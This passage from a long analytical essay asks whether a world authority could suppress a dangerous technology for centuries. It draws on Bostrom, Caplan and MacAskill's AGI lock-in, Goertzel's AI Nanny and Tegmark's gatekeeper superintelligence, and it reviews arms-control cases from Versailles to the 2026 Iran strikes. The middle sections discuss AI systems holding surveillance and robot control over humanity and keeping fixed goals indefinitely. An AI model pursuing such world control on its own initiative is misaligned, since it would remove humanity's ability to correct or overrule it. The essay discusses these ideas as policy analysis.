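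Tabarrok expects the authority to go further and look for new dangerous technologies. It must stay in power to enforce anything, and destructive weapons would help. It would also have a motive to suppress harmless inventions that might make its subjects richer and more independent. Tabarrok infers this from incentives, and a government with secure power might not feel the need to do either. But if the ceiling on technology depends on the authority staying stronger than everyone else, the authority will always have a reason to do weapons research.

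Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which the surveillance system works only if several independent parties agree, and officials see only the information they need. This would make it harder for one official to abuse the system. But each party could also delay action, and an attempt that took only days could succeed before they all agreed.

The exemption can be narrower for some technologies. Inspectors can look for secret uranium enrichment without owning a bomb, and conventional aircraft can destroy an enrichment plant. But if a state evaded these controls and built nuclear weapons, an authority that had none might not be able to disarm it. Giving up the exemption removes one source of breaches but makes any breach much harder to reverse.

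### Is the world vulnerable at all?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he says he has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Hanson worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, and thinks Bostrom should have looked harder for new dangers in stronger government.

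But past trends may be a poor guide to the next discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there until someone learned enough chemistry to start one, but the burning magnesium could then release oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a single discovery could end a long record of safety. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such discoveries are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing or global governance. He thinks too many people assume the Friendly World Hypothesis without argument.

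This dispute matters less for a technology that a society has already had and lost. The authority only needs to show that this technology is dangerous enough, not that some unknown invention could destroy civilisation. The objections to the authority's methods apply just as strongly to lost technologies as to unknown ones.

As an alternative to control, Tabarrok suggests speeding up research so that protective technologies arrive sooner. Suppose that 100 inventions remain, including one catastrophe and one antidote, and that they arrive in random order. If they come one at a time, the antidote has an even chance of arriving before the catastrophe. If they come ten at a time, the chance that it arrives before the catastrophe or in the same batch is about 55 per cent. In this model, much wider research helps only slightly. The model also assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone discovers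 it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a germ only once.

Nielsen would rather improve surveillance than either accept the panopticon or rule surveillance out. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would both detect catastrophic threats and protect liberty. He hasn't worked out how to build one, but Brewer describes a technique that does something similar on a small scale. Police who want to know which phones were near several crime scenes can compare encrypted lists and learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. This works because the police can say exactly what they are looking for. It would be much harder to define a search that covers every possible route to a forbidden technology.

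## Could such an authority last, and could a machine do the job?

A world authority could not be defeated by a foreign rival, which is one of the main ways governments fall. It would still have to replace its leaders, survive revolts and stay committed to its mission. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could solve those problems and let an authority pursue the same goals for millions of years. AI might well preserve a goal for that long, but a ceiling on technology also depends on choosing the right goal and recognising new ways around that limit.

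### How regimes end

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or only by accident. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. If these endings were lucky accidents, future dictators might learn from them how to rule indefinitely.

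*Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes to outside competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. According to the article, no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than about a century. The Kim dynasty had ruled North Korea for 76 years when the article appeared.

An authority that enforced one narrow ceiling wouldn't have to be totalitarian, and it could change almost everything else about itself. But it might also stop enforcing the ceiling without losing power. After Stalin and Mao died, their parties ruled for decades more, while new leaders dropped policies that the two men had imposed by mass violence.

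Suppose the authority's leaders serve for 20 years on average, so it has about 50 successions in a thousand years. If each new leader has a 98 per cent chance of continuing the policy, the chance that all 50 will is only 36 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each leader would need to be about 99.8 per cent likely to continue the policy.

Success would make such an authority harder to sustain. After a few centuries without a breach, nobody alive would have seen what the forbidden technology could do, and the burdens of suppressing it would be much more obvious than the benefits. Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's extracts, argued that a world government would be less likely to turn despotic because it would have no foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. But an enforcing authority would need such powers for as long as it suppressed the technology, so it would have to justify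 them some other way.

### A world with no outside

Caplan thinks foreign rivals make the succession problem much worse. A totalitarian regime needs successors who share its founders' commitment. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let potential successors learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the successors learn may destroy their commitment. A world government could shut out these influences without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore concludes that the great political danger is moving towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

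*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A government that ruled the whole Earth wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach.

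He lists several things that limit the damage when an ordinary state goes wrong. Other states may overtake it, invade it or set its people an example. Some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may filter in. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Their absence would also make a ceiling easier to enforce, because emigrants and foreign technology can both spread forbidden knowledge.

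Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. This is partly true by definition, since an agency that can't prevent every threat to its supremacy isn't a singleton. An actual world government might have that ability and later lose it. A democratic world republic could also be perfectly secure and still lift its limit on technology after an election.

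One of his examples has no government, only a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had adopted it, the rest would gain by joining. A taboo on some technology might spread this way, and it would have no leader to replace. But it would work only if people could tell who was obeying, and secret work on the technology would be hard to detect.

### Giving the job to a machine

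In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would allow an authority to last far longer. They call a feature of the world "locked in" at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

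In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution for ever. The power would build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then either give this AGI control of the government, or make sure that all military and police machines obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. Because the working AGIs would change as they learn, it would also reload the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of the Supreme Court.

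For a technological ceiling, the constitution would be the ban on the technology. The AGI wouldn't age, so it would need no successor. It could replace soldiers and police officers who might otherwise join a revolt. If it controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals.

An AGI's goals could last because computers can copy information almost perfectly and correct the errors. Suppose the authority keeps five copies of the AGI, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year it compares them and replaces any that disagree with the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least three copies become corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million. People have no comparable way to pass on their convictions. But as Sandberg and Armstrong warned about backups in general, a single event that affected every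 copy would defeat this method.

MacAskill adds that advanced technology could let a regime choose the preferences of the AIs it creates, and perhaps those of human children. People designed to approve of the regime would not want to rebel, so it wouldn't need to watch them. This would help maintain a ceiling on technology more than better policing could, because there would be fewer attempts to break it.

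An authority wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer terms aren't enough unless the risk per term also falls. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every term, it has only a 48 per cent chance of completing seven terms, or 1,270 years, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each term, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

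### A fixed goal in a changing world

Perfect copying would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If they defined the threshold by a list of machines, a completely loyal enforcer would ignore anyone who reached it with an unlisted machine. If they defined it too broadly, the enforcer would keep blocking harmless industry even after everyone had seen the error.

The enforcer would also have to learn, because people would keep finding new routes to the threshold. MacAskill relies on the original AGI to check that learning hasn't changed the goals of later versions. But the original would have only the science of its own time, so it might not be able to tell whether a later version had responded sensibly to an unfamiliar technology or drifted from its purpose. If the enforcer had a major update once a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, it would have a 37 per cent chance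 of lasting a thousand years, the same as if it missed 1 per cent of attempts that came once a decade.

Some of MacAskill's reasons for expecting stability don't apply to a ceiling. He expects upheavals caused by new technology to stop once civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could. A broad ceiling would keep the world from reaching that point, unless the authority greatly widened its own exemption from the ban and continued the research alone. Under a narrow ceiling, other research could continue, but each discovery on the way to maturity might provide a new way to build the forbidden technology.

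He also thinks the balance of power could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack. That would help existing governments survive, but it could make a ceiling on technology unenforceable, because a country that nobody could successfully attack would be an ideal place to build the forbidden technology. The authority would need enforcers inside every country before defence gained the advantage.

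MacAskill describes how countries could bind themselves without a world government. They could agree on a treaty and verify that all military and police machines on both sides would obey it. Verifying this would require them to read an AGI's goals from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. MacAskill thinks future research could make that possible in principle.

Keeping copies of the AGI in many places makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal. If each site has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a theft each year, a single site has a 90 per cent chance of going a thousand years without one, while ten sites together have only a 37 per cent chance. When the ceiling is a ban on advanced AI, any theft could breach it.

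Lock-in would also require someone to gain enough power to set the system up. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but he admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of that detail, though its main claim is only about what AGI would make technically possible.

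80,000 Hours roughly estimated that a dictator would have a 5 per cent chance of achieving permanent rule if technology allowed it and the dictator tried. It put the overall risk of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. Caplan's estimate, repeated on Econlib (2008), was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. All these figures are guesses about tyranny in general. A lasting world dictatorship might have no interest in suppressing the dangerous technology, or might want to use it.

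### The AI Nanny

A machine enforcer could also have a fixed term. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technologies while they worked out how to create a superintelligence that respected human values.

Goertzel would give it several goals. It would have to:

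- keep its original goals and avoid rapidly changing its own intelligence
- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

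He chose 200 years for convenience, and thinks a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also covers a nanny built to prevent superintelligence for ever.

If most people came to want a technology that the nanny was supposed to block, it would have to break one of its rules. The majority rule lets people end a ceiling they no longer want, but a persuasive movement could use it to end the ceiling while the technology was still dangerous.

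The nanny's job would probably get harder as the handover approached. The delay is meant to give people 200 years to learn how to build the kind of machine the nanny is holding back, so by the end they might be able to build one quickly. Goertzel expects the nanny to manage because it would be so much more intelligent than people, and he compares it to a bright person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. But he would also keep it from quickly increasing its own intelligence, while people could go on improving their tools.

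Goertzel thinks the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, and that a machine with explicit goals would have no reason to turn selfish. He is less confident that anyone could specify the goals precisely, which he calls "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He also expects a nanny to be easier to make from a system with explicit goals than from one that imitates the brain and that its designers don't fully understand. Today's leading AI models are closer to the harder case, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from goals someone wrote into them.

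According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny would give people little extra time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before they could safely switch it on.

Goertzel had already rejected as implausible an even stronger objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly as it redesigned itself. He argued that the nanny wouldn't have to preserve its goals through radical self-improvement. That removes one very difficult problem, but the nanny would still have to interpret vague instructions, accept correction, and behave well while controlling the world's robots, and a serious mistake in any of these could be irreversible. Muehlhauser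 and Salamon's reply is weaker when the forbidden technology is a weapon, because even people who knew how to build a safe superintelligence might want a machine to keep others from making nuclear bombs or engineered germs.

### The gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a machine with a narrower job, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while otherwise interfering as little as possible. People might live among robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress would remain limited for ever.

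The gatekeeper is one of Tegmark's twelve possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In another, a "benevolent dictator" AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, with most people's approval. The gatekeeper would leave far more to human choice. Bostrom had earlier imagined a similar machine that would enforce a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life.

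The gatekeeper's goal is simpler than the nanny's because it doesn't have to cure diseases or work out what a majority would oppose. But its builders would have to make an actual superintelligence safe on the first attempt, without the 200 years of research that the nanny is supposed to provide. They would also have to define superintelligence well enough for the gatekeeper to recognise every route to it. If a large network of weaker machines could together outthink humanity, the gatekeeper would have to decide whether the network counts as a superintelligence even though no single machine in it does.

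Even a gatekeeper built to interfere as little as possible might have to interfere a great deal. If advances in computing made superintelligence easy to build, it might have to restrict ordinary computers, much as the police in Bostrom's easy nukes story have to confiscate glass. Unlike the nanny, the gatekeeper has no set date for handing over control, so the people living under it would have to hope that its builders had made the right decision for every later generation.

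### Enforcers from elsewhere

An enforcer from outside Earth wouldn't have to protect its equipment from the resets it imposed here. The astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, in his "zoo hypothesis", that advanced extraterrestrials may know about us and deliberately leave us alone. In Martyn Fogg's "interdict hypothesis" of 1987, the civilisations of a long-settled galaxy agree to keep away from inhabited planets. Both were proposed to explain why we see no aliens, and neither requires the aliens to suppress technology. If they do impose a ceiling on us, it must be above nuclear weapons. A common objection is that every member of such a group would have to comply, because a single civilisation, or a faction within one, could break the silence. If a thousand civilisations each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of obeying the rule for some period, the chance that all of them obeyed would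 be only 37 per cent. The rule would be safer if one civilisation could police the others, but it would then depend on that civilisation keeping both its power and its purpose. Aliens could also end a ceiling. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to MacAskill that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

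## Have states kept a rival from regaining a forbidden weapon?

States have kept rivals from regaining forbidden weapons for years at a time, but none of the controls described here lasted twenty years against an unwilling rival. The victors of the Second World War lifted most of their controls on Germany and Japan within about ten years. Both countries still have no nuclear weapons eight decades after their defeat, and since most of the controls were lifted, this has been mainly by choice.

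| Country | Main things forbidden | How long the limits held | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from 1920 | Large army, air force, tanks, submarines, poison gas | About 15 years, with secret violations | Germany rearmed openly and nobody stopped it |
| West Germany, from 1945 | Arms, aircraft, military research | About 10 years | The Allies lifted most of the limits |
| Japan, from 1945 | Arms, aircraft, nuclear research | About 7 years | The occupation ended |
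| Iraq, from 1991 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles | 12 years | An American-led invasion |
| North Korea, from 1994 | Plutonium production | About 8 years | The deal collapsed |
| Iran, from 2016 | All but low-level uranium enrichment | About 3½ years | The United States left the deal, and Iran later exceeded its limits |

These enforcers had an easier job than an authority restraining a whole civilisation would have. They had to watch only one country at a time, and they could keep the forbidden weapons themselves.

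### Inspectors in Germany, 1920–1927

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers so that it couldn't build up a reserve by training new recruits every year. Germany could have no military aircraft, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and it could make arms only in factories the Allies had approved.

Allied inspectors started work in January 1920. They visited barracks and factories across Germany and oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. Heavy guns are hard to hide, so this part went fairly well. It was harder to stop Germany from preparing to rearm later. German officials obstructed visits and hid weapons, and inspections largely stopped after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The inspectors found many violations during a general inspection in 1924. But Britain was keener than France to settle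 matters with Germany, and the Allies withdrew the inspectors in January 1927, a few months after Germany joined the League of Nations. The League had the right to order further investigations but never ordered any.

By then, the German army was doing forbidden work in the Soviet Union. It had a flying school at Lipetsk, which trained about 120 fighter pilots before closing in 1933, and later opened a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. The navy secretly backed an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign customers. One of these boats, built in Finland, became the model for the first new German submarines of 1935.

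In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced them in parliament. Despite these warnings, the Allied inspectors left the next month.

The secret work was far too small to give Germany a modern army, but it preserved tacit knowledge by giving a few hundred people practice with weapons that Germany didn't officially have. When Hitler came to power in 1933, the country still had no tank divisions and hardly any combat aircraft. In March 1935 he brought back conscription and announced that Germany had an air force. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build submarines again. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, neither Britain nor France used force to remove them. Germany invaded Poland four and a half years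 after Hitler's announcement.

The Treaty of Versailles kept Germany militarily weak for about fifteen years. It failed because the Allies gave up enforcing its limits, even though they knew about the violations and all the governments behind the treaty were still in place.

### Controls on research after 1945

In 1945 the victors occupied all of Germany and Japan, so they could control laboratories as well as arsenals. Control Council Law No. 25, which the four occupying powers issued for Germany in April 1946, banned mainly military research and applied research on a list of subjects that included nuclear physics, aircraft design and rocket propulsion. Scientists needed permission to work on a second list of subjects. Laboratories needed authorisation to operate and had to report on their work.

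The occupiers also removed German experts. The United States recruited more than 1,500 scientists and engineers, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 specialists east, mostly against their will. Germany lost their skills, but the enforcers used them to build bigger rockets than Germany had built.

American soldiers destroyed the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka in November 1945 and dumped the Tokyo machines in Tokyo Bay. Cyclotrons were valuable for physics and medicine but could not have produced useful quantities of bomb material. American scientists protested, and the War Department admitted its mistake. An authority that defined the precursors of a weapon too broadly might likewise destroy useful scientific equipment, but everywhere.

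The occupation also forbade the Japanese to build, own or even study aircraft. Many aircraft engineers found work on cars and trains instead. Tadanao Miki, who had designed a naval bomber, helped design the first bullet train. When the ban ended in 1952, Japan's aircraft makers had missed the change from propellers to jets, and they restarted by repairing American aircraft and building them under licence. This suggests a short ban can leave a country far behind its rivals. But Japan narrowed the gap by learning from foreign companies, which wouldn't be possible under a worldwide ban.

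The victors lifted most of these limits because the Cold War made them want Germany and Japan as allies. Japan regained its independence in 1952 and West Germany most of its sovereignty in 1955. The United States kept troops in both countries and promised to defend them, so they had less use for nuclear weapons of their own. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory and accepted inspection by its new allies.

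Neither Germany nor Japan is below the capability threshold today. Germany has a plant that enriches uranium, and Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Japan could probably build a bomb fairly quickly if it decided to. Their restraint has lasted, though, and voters and governments in both countries mostly share it. It followed total defeat, years of military occupation and a defence guarantee now more than seventy years old, and few enforcers could offer or impose all three.

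### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Israel was trying to stop Iraq's nuclear programme after diplomacy and sabotage had failed. In 1979 explosions in France had damaged the reactor cores awaiting shipment, and someone, probably Israel, had killed three scientists working on the project.

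The reactor was less dangerous than Israel feared. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year. The CIA expected 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even if Iraq could have built the most advanced kind of bomb, which needs about 5 kilograms, making enough plutonium would have taken between about eight months and five years.

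Iraq would also have had to avoid detection. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were due to visit every few weeks. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter thinks France would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

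After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a bomb. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and a budget of $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter's Iraqi witnesses disagree on many points, and one called another a "professional liar", so the exact figures may be wrong. But other researchers also describe a much larger effort after 1981.

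Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists and found that their work before the raid had been directionless and disorganised. Reiter gives more weight to Iraq's earlier ambitions, because Saddam reportedly ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb. Both agree that the raid made Saddam more determined.

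It also made the programme much harder to detect. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Jafar persuaded Saddam not to leave, arguing that Iraq could learn how to deceive the inspectors if it stayed. The inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise factories, spread them out and build them with walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the rest of the building standing.

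Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best so far. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and argues that losing the reactor pushed it from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter answers that inspectors would have kept Iraq from using the reactor's plutonium anyway. He adds that Iraq hadn't solved other problems it would have faced with either material, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core.

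Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a serious secret programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq was also still some way from the "threshold" in August 1990, when it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected the thousand to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. If the raid did gain ten years, Israel could take little credit for how they ended, because the war and the inspection regime resulted from Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

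### Disarmed but not believed

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites but missed significant parts of its enrichment programme because they didn't know those parts existed, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Inspectors later found and destroyed them.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UN inspectors had the right to go anywhere and interview anyone, though Iraq often obstructed them. Trade sanctions, which had begun when Iraq invaded Kuwait, would stay until it complied. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return until November 2002.

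This combination worked. After the 2003 invasion, the United States and Britain sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for forbidden weapons. It had more than 1,200 experts and could go wherever it wanted in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute. The group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991, and it didn't find the equipment Iraq would have needed to cast the metal parts of a bomb. It also "found no evidence to suggest concerted efforts to restart" the nuclear programme, the Arms Control Association reported. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its later stages, testified that Iraq's ability to produce nuclear weapons and keep the right staff was decaying.

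That decay is some of the best evidence that a state can lose a capability under pressure. It continued for almost four years with no inspectors in the country. But the decay depended on the pressure. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer believed Saddam probably meant to restart his weapons programmes if the UN lifted the sanctions, although investigators had found no formal written plan.

The enforcers didn't know they had succeeded. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported that his teams had found no chemical or biological weapons, though one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range. The IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion began the next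 month.

The mistake had many causes, but one of them would be a problem for any authority enforcing a ban. Finding nothing is reassuring only if inspectors would have found a programme that existed. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance of a secret programme. If inspectors would find such a programme 80 per cent of the time and they report nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 17 per cent. If they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. Iraq had fooled inspectors throughout the 1980s, which made its later truthful denials hard to believe. It had also destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in secret in 1991, without keeping records that could prove it.

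Even before the false alarm, the sanctions had impoverished most Iraqis for more than a decade. The main stated purpose of the invasion was to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops.

### Do air strikes delay the bomb?

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The strikes that worked came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when they are hardest to justify under international law, so an enforcer that waits for clear proof will probably act too late.

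The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. As Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer show, it is disputed even whether the raid on Iraq slowed or sped up its programme in the long term. States also choose their targets, so the record leaves out programmes they didn't bomb because a raid looked hopeless. That would make bombing look more effective than it would be against a typical programme.

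Syria is the clearest success. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria is not known to have replaced it. Ramberg attributes this to Syria's lack of scientists who could rebuild the reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that the whole target was in one place. After 2011 a civil war left the government with more urgent problems, so we can't credit the raid with all the years Syria has gone without a known replacement.

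Braut-Hegghammer offers a general explanation in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the target has got:

- A country at an early stage may decide that starting again costs too much, especially if it can't find new suppliers.
- A country part of the way to producing its own fissile material may give up or try harder. Rebuilding has become more expensive, but its leaders now have a stronger reason to want a deterrent.
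- A country that can already produce fissile material can rebuild fastest and has the most invested. An attack may persuade hesitant leaders to build a bomb.

She calls this a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. Syria fits the first group, and Iraq probably falls between the first and second.

It also implies that a reset works best on a society that has never reached the threshold. If a society has reached it, its engineers will still know what to rebuild after a raid.

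### North Korea

Sometimes an enforcer can't strike because the target can hit back. In 1994 the American government considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that if the United States tried another Osirak there, "they will be coming south." Seoul and its millions of people were within range of North Korean artillery.

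The United States instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of new power reactors. Braut-Hegghammer treats this period as evidence that engagement contains a nuclear programme better than isolation does. But the deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

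North Korea's conventional weapons protected it from attack before it had nuclear weapons. It needed to evade enforcement only once, and trying to disarm it by force has become more dangerous every year since its first nuclear test.

### Iran before the bombing

Iran's enemies tried sabotage first. The computer worm Stuxnet, almost certainly an American and Israeli project, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Israel also appears to have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Ramberg judged that cyberattacks had delayed Iran by only months and that the killings had made no material difference.

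In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want, and it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors could monitor its plants continuously. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Some limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, so the deal would only have delayed Iran even if everyone had kept to it.

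The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. As in the 1920s, an enforcer abandoned the system before the target openly did, but this time because its new president thought the terms were too weak.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

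Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war that the United States later joined. Michael Eisenstadt's *After the Bombing*, published by the Washington Institute, reports that Israel struck about a dozen sites and killed nearly twenty nuclear scientists. Israel also bombed the power supply at Natanz, because centrifuges tear themselves apart if they stop in an uncontrolled way. American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs down two ventilation shafts at Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

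Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they put the figure at nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added between three and nine months.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported that, after two months of fighting and ceasefire, the estimated time Iran would need to build a weapon was still nine months to a year. American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets, and analysts thought few important nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy.

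The Israeli commentator Ron Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put the delay at three to five years. The two estimates may not be measuring the same thing. The American figure is for a single weapon, and a country could rush to build one crude bomb long before it had restored its factories. That figure also counts from a decision to build the weapon, which Iran may never make, so it could stay the same for most of a year.

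The killing of scientists adds to the uncertainty. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", which is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about tacit knowledge. Losing nearly twenty specialists at once might do more damage than the earlier killings, but nobody outside Iran knows whom they had trained.

An enforcer that relied on bombing alone would have to strike again before each delay ran out. Erin Dumbacher, in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, uses the phrase "mow the grass" for such repeated strikes. If the target country restarted work immediately every time, a six-month delay would mean 200 rounds of strikes in a century, and a four-year delay would mean 25. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of coming in time and working, the chance of every round succeeding would be 13 per cent with six-month delays and 78 per cent with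 four-year delays.

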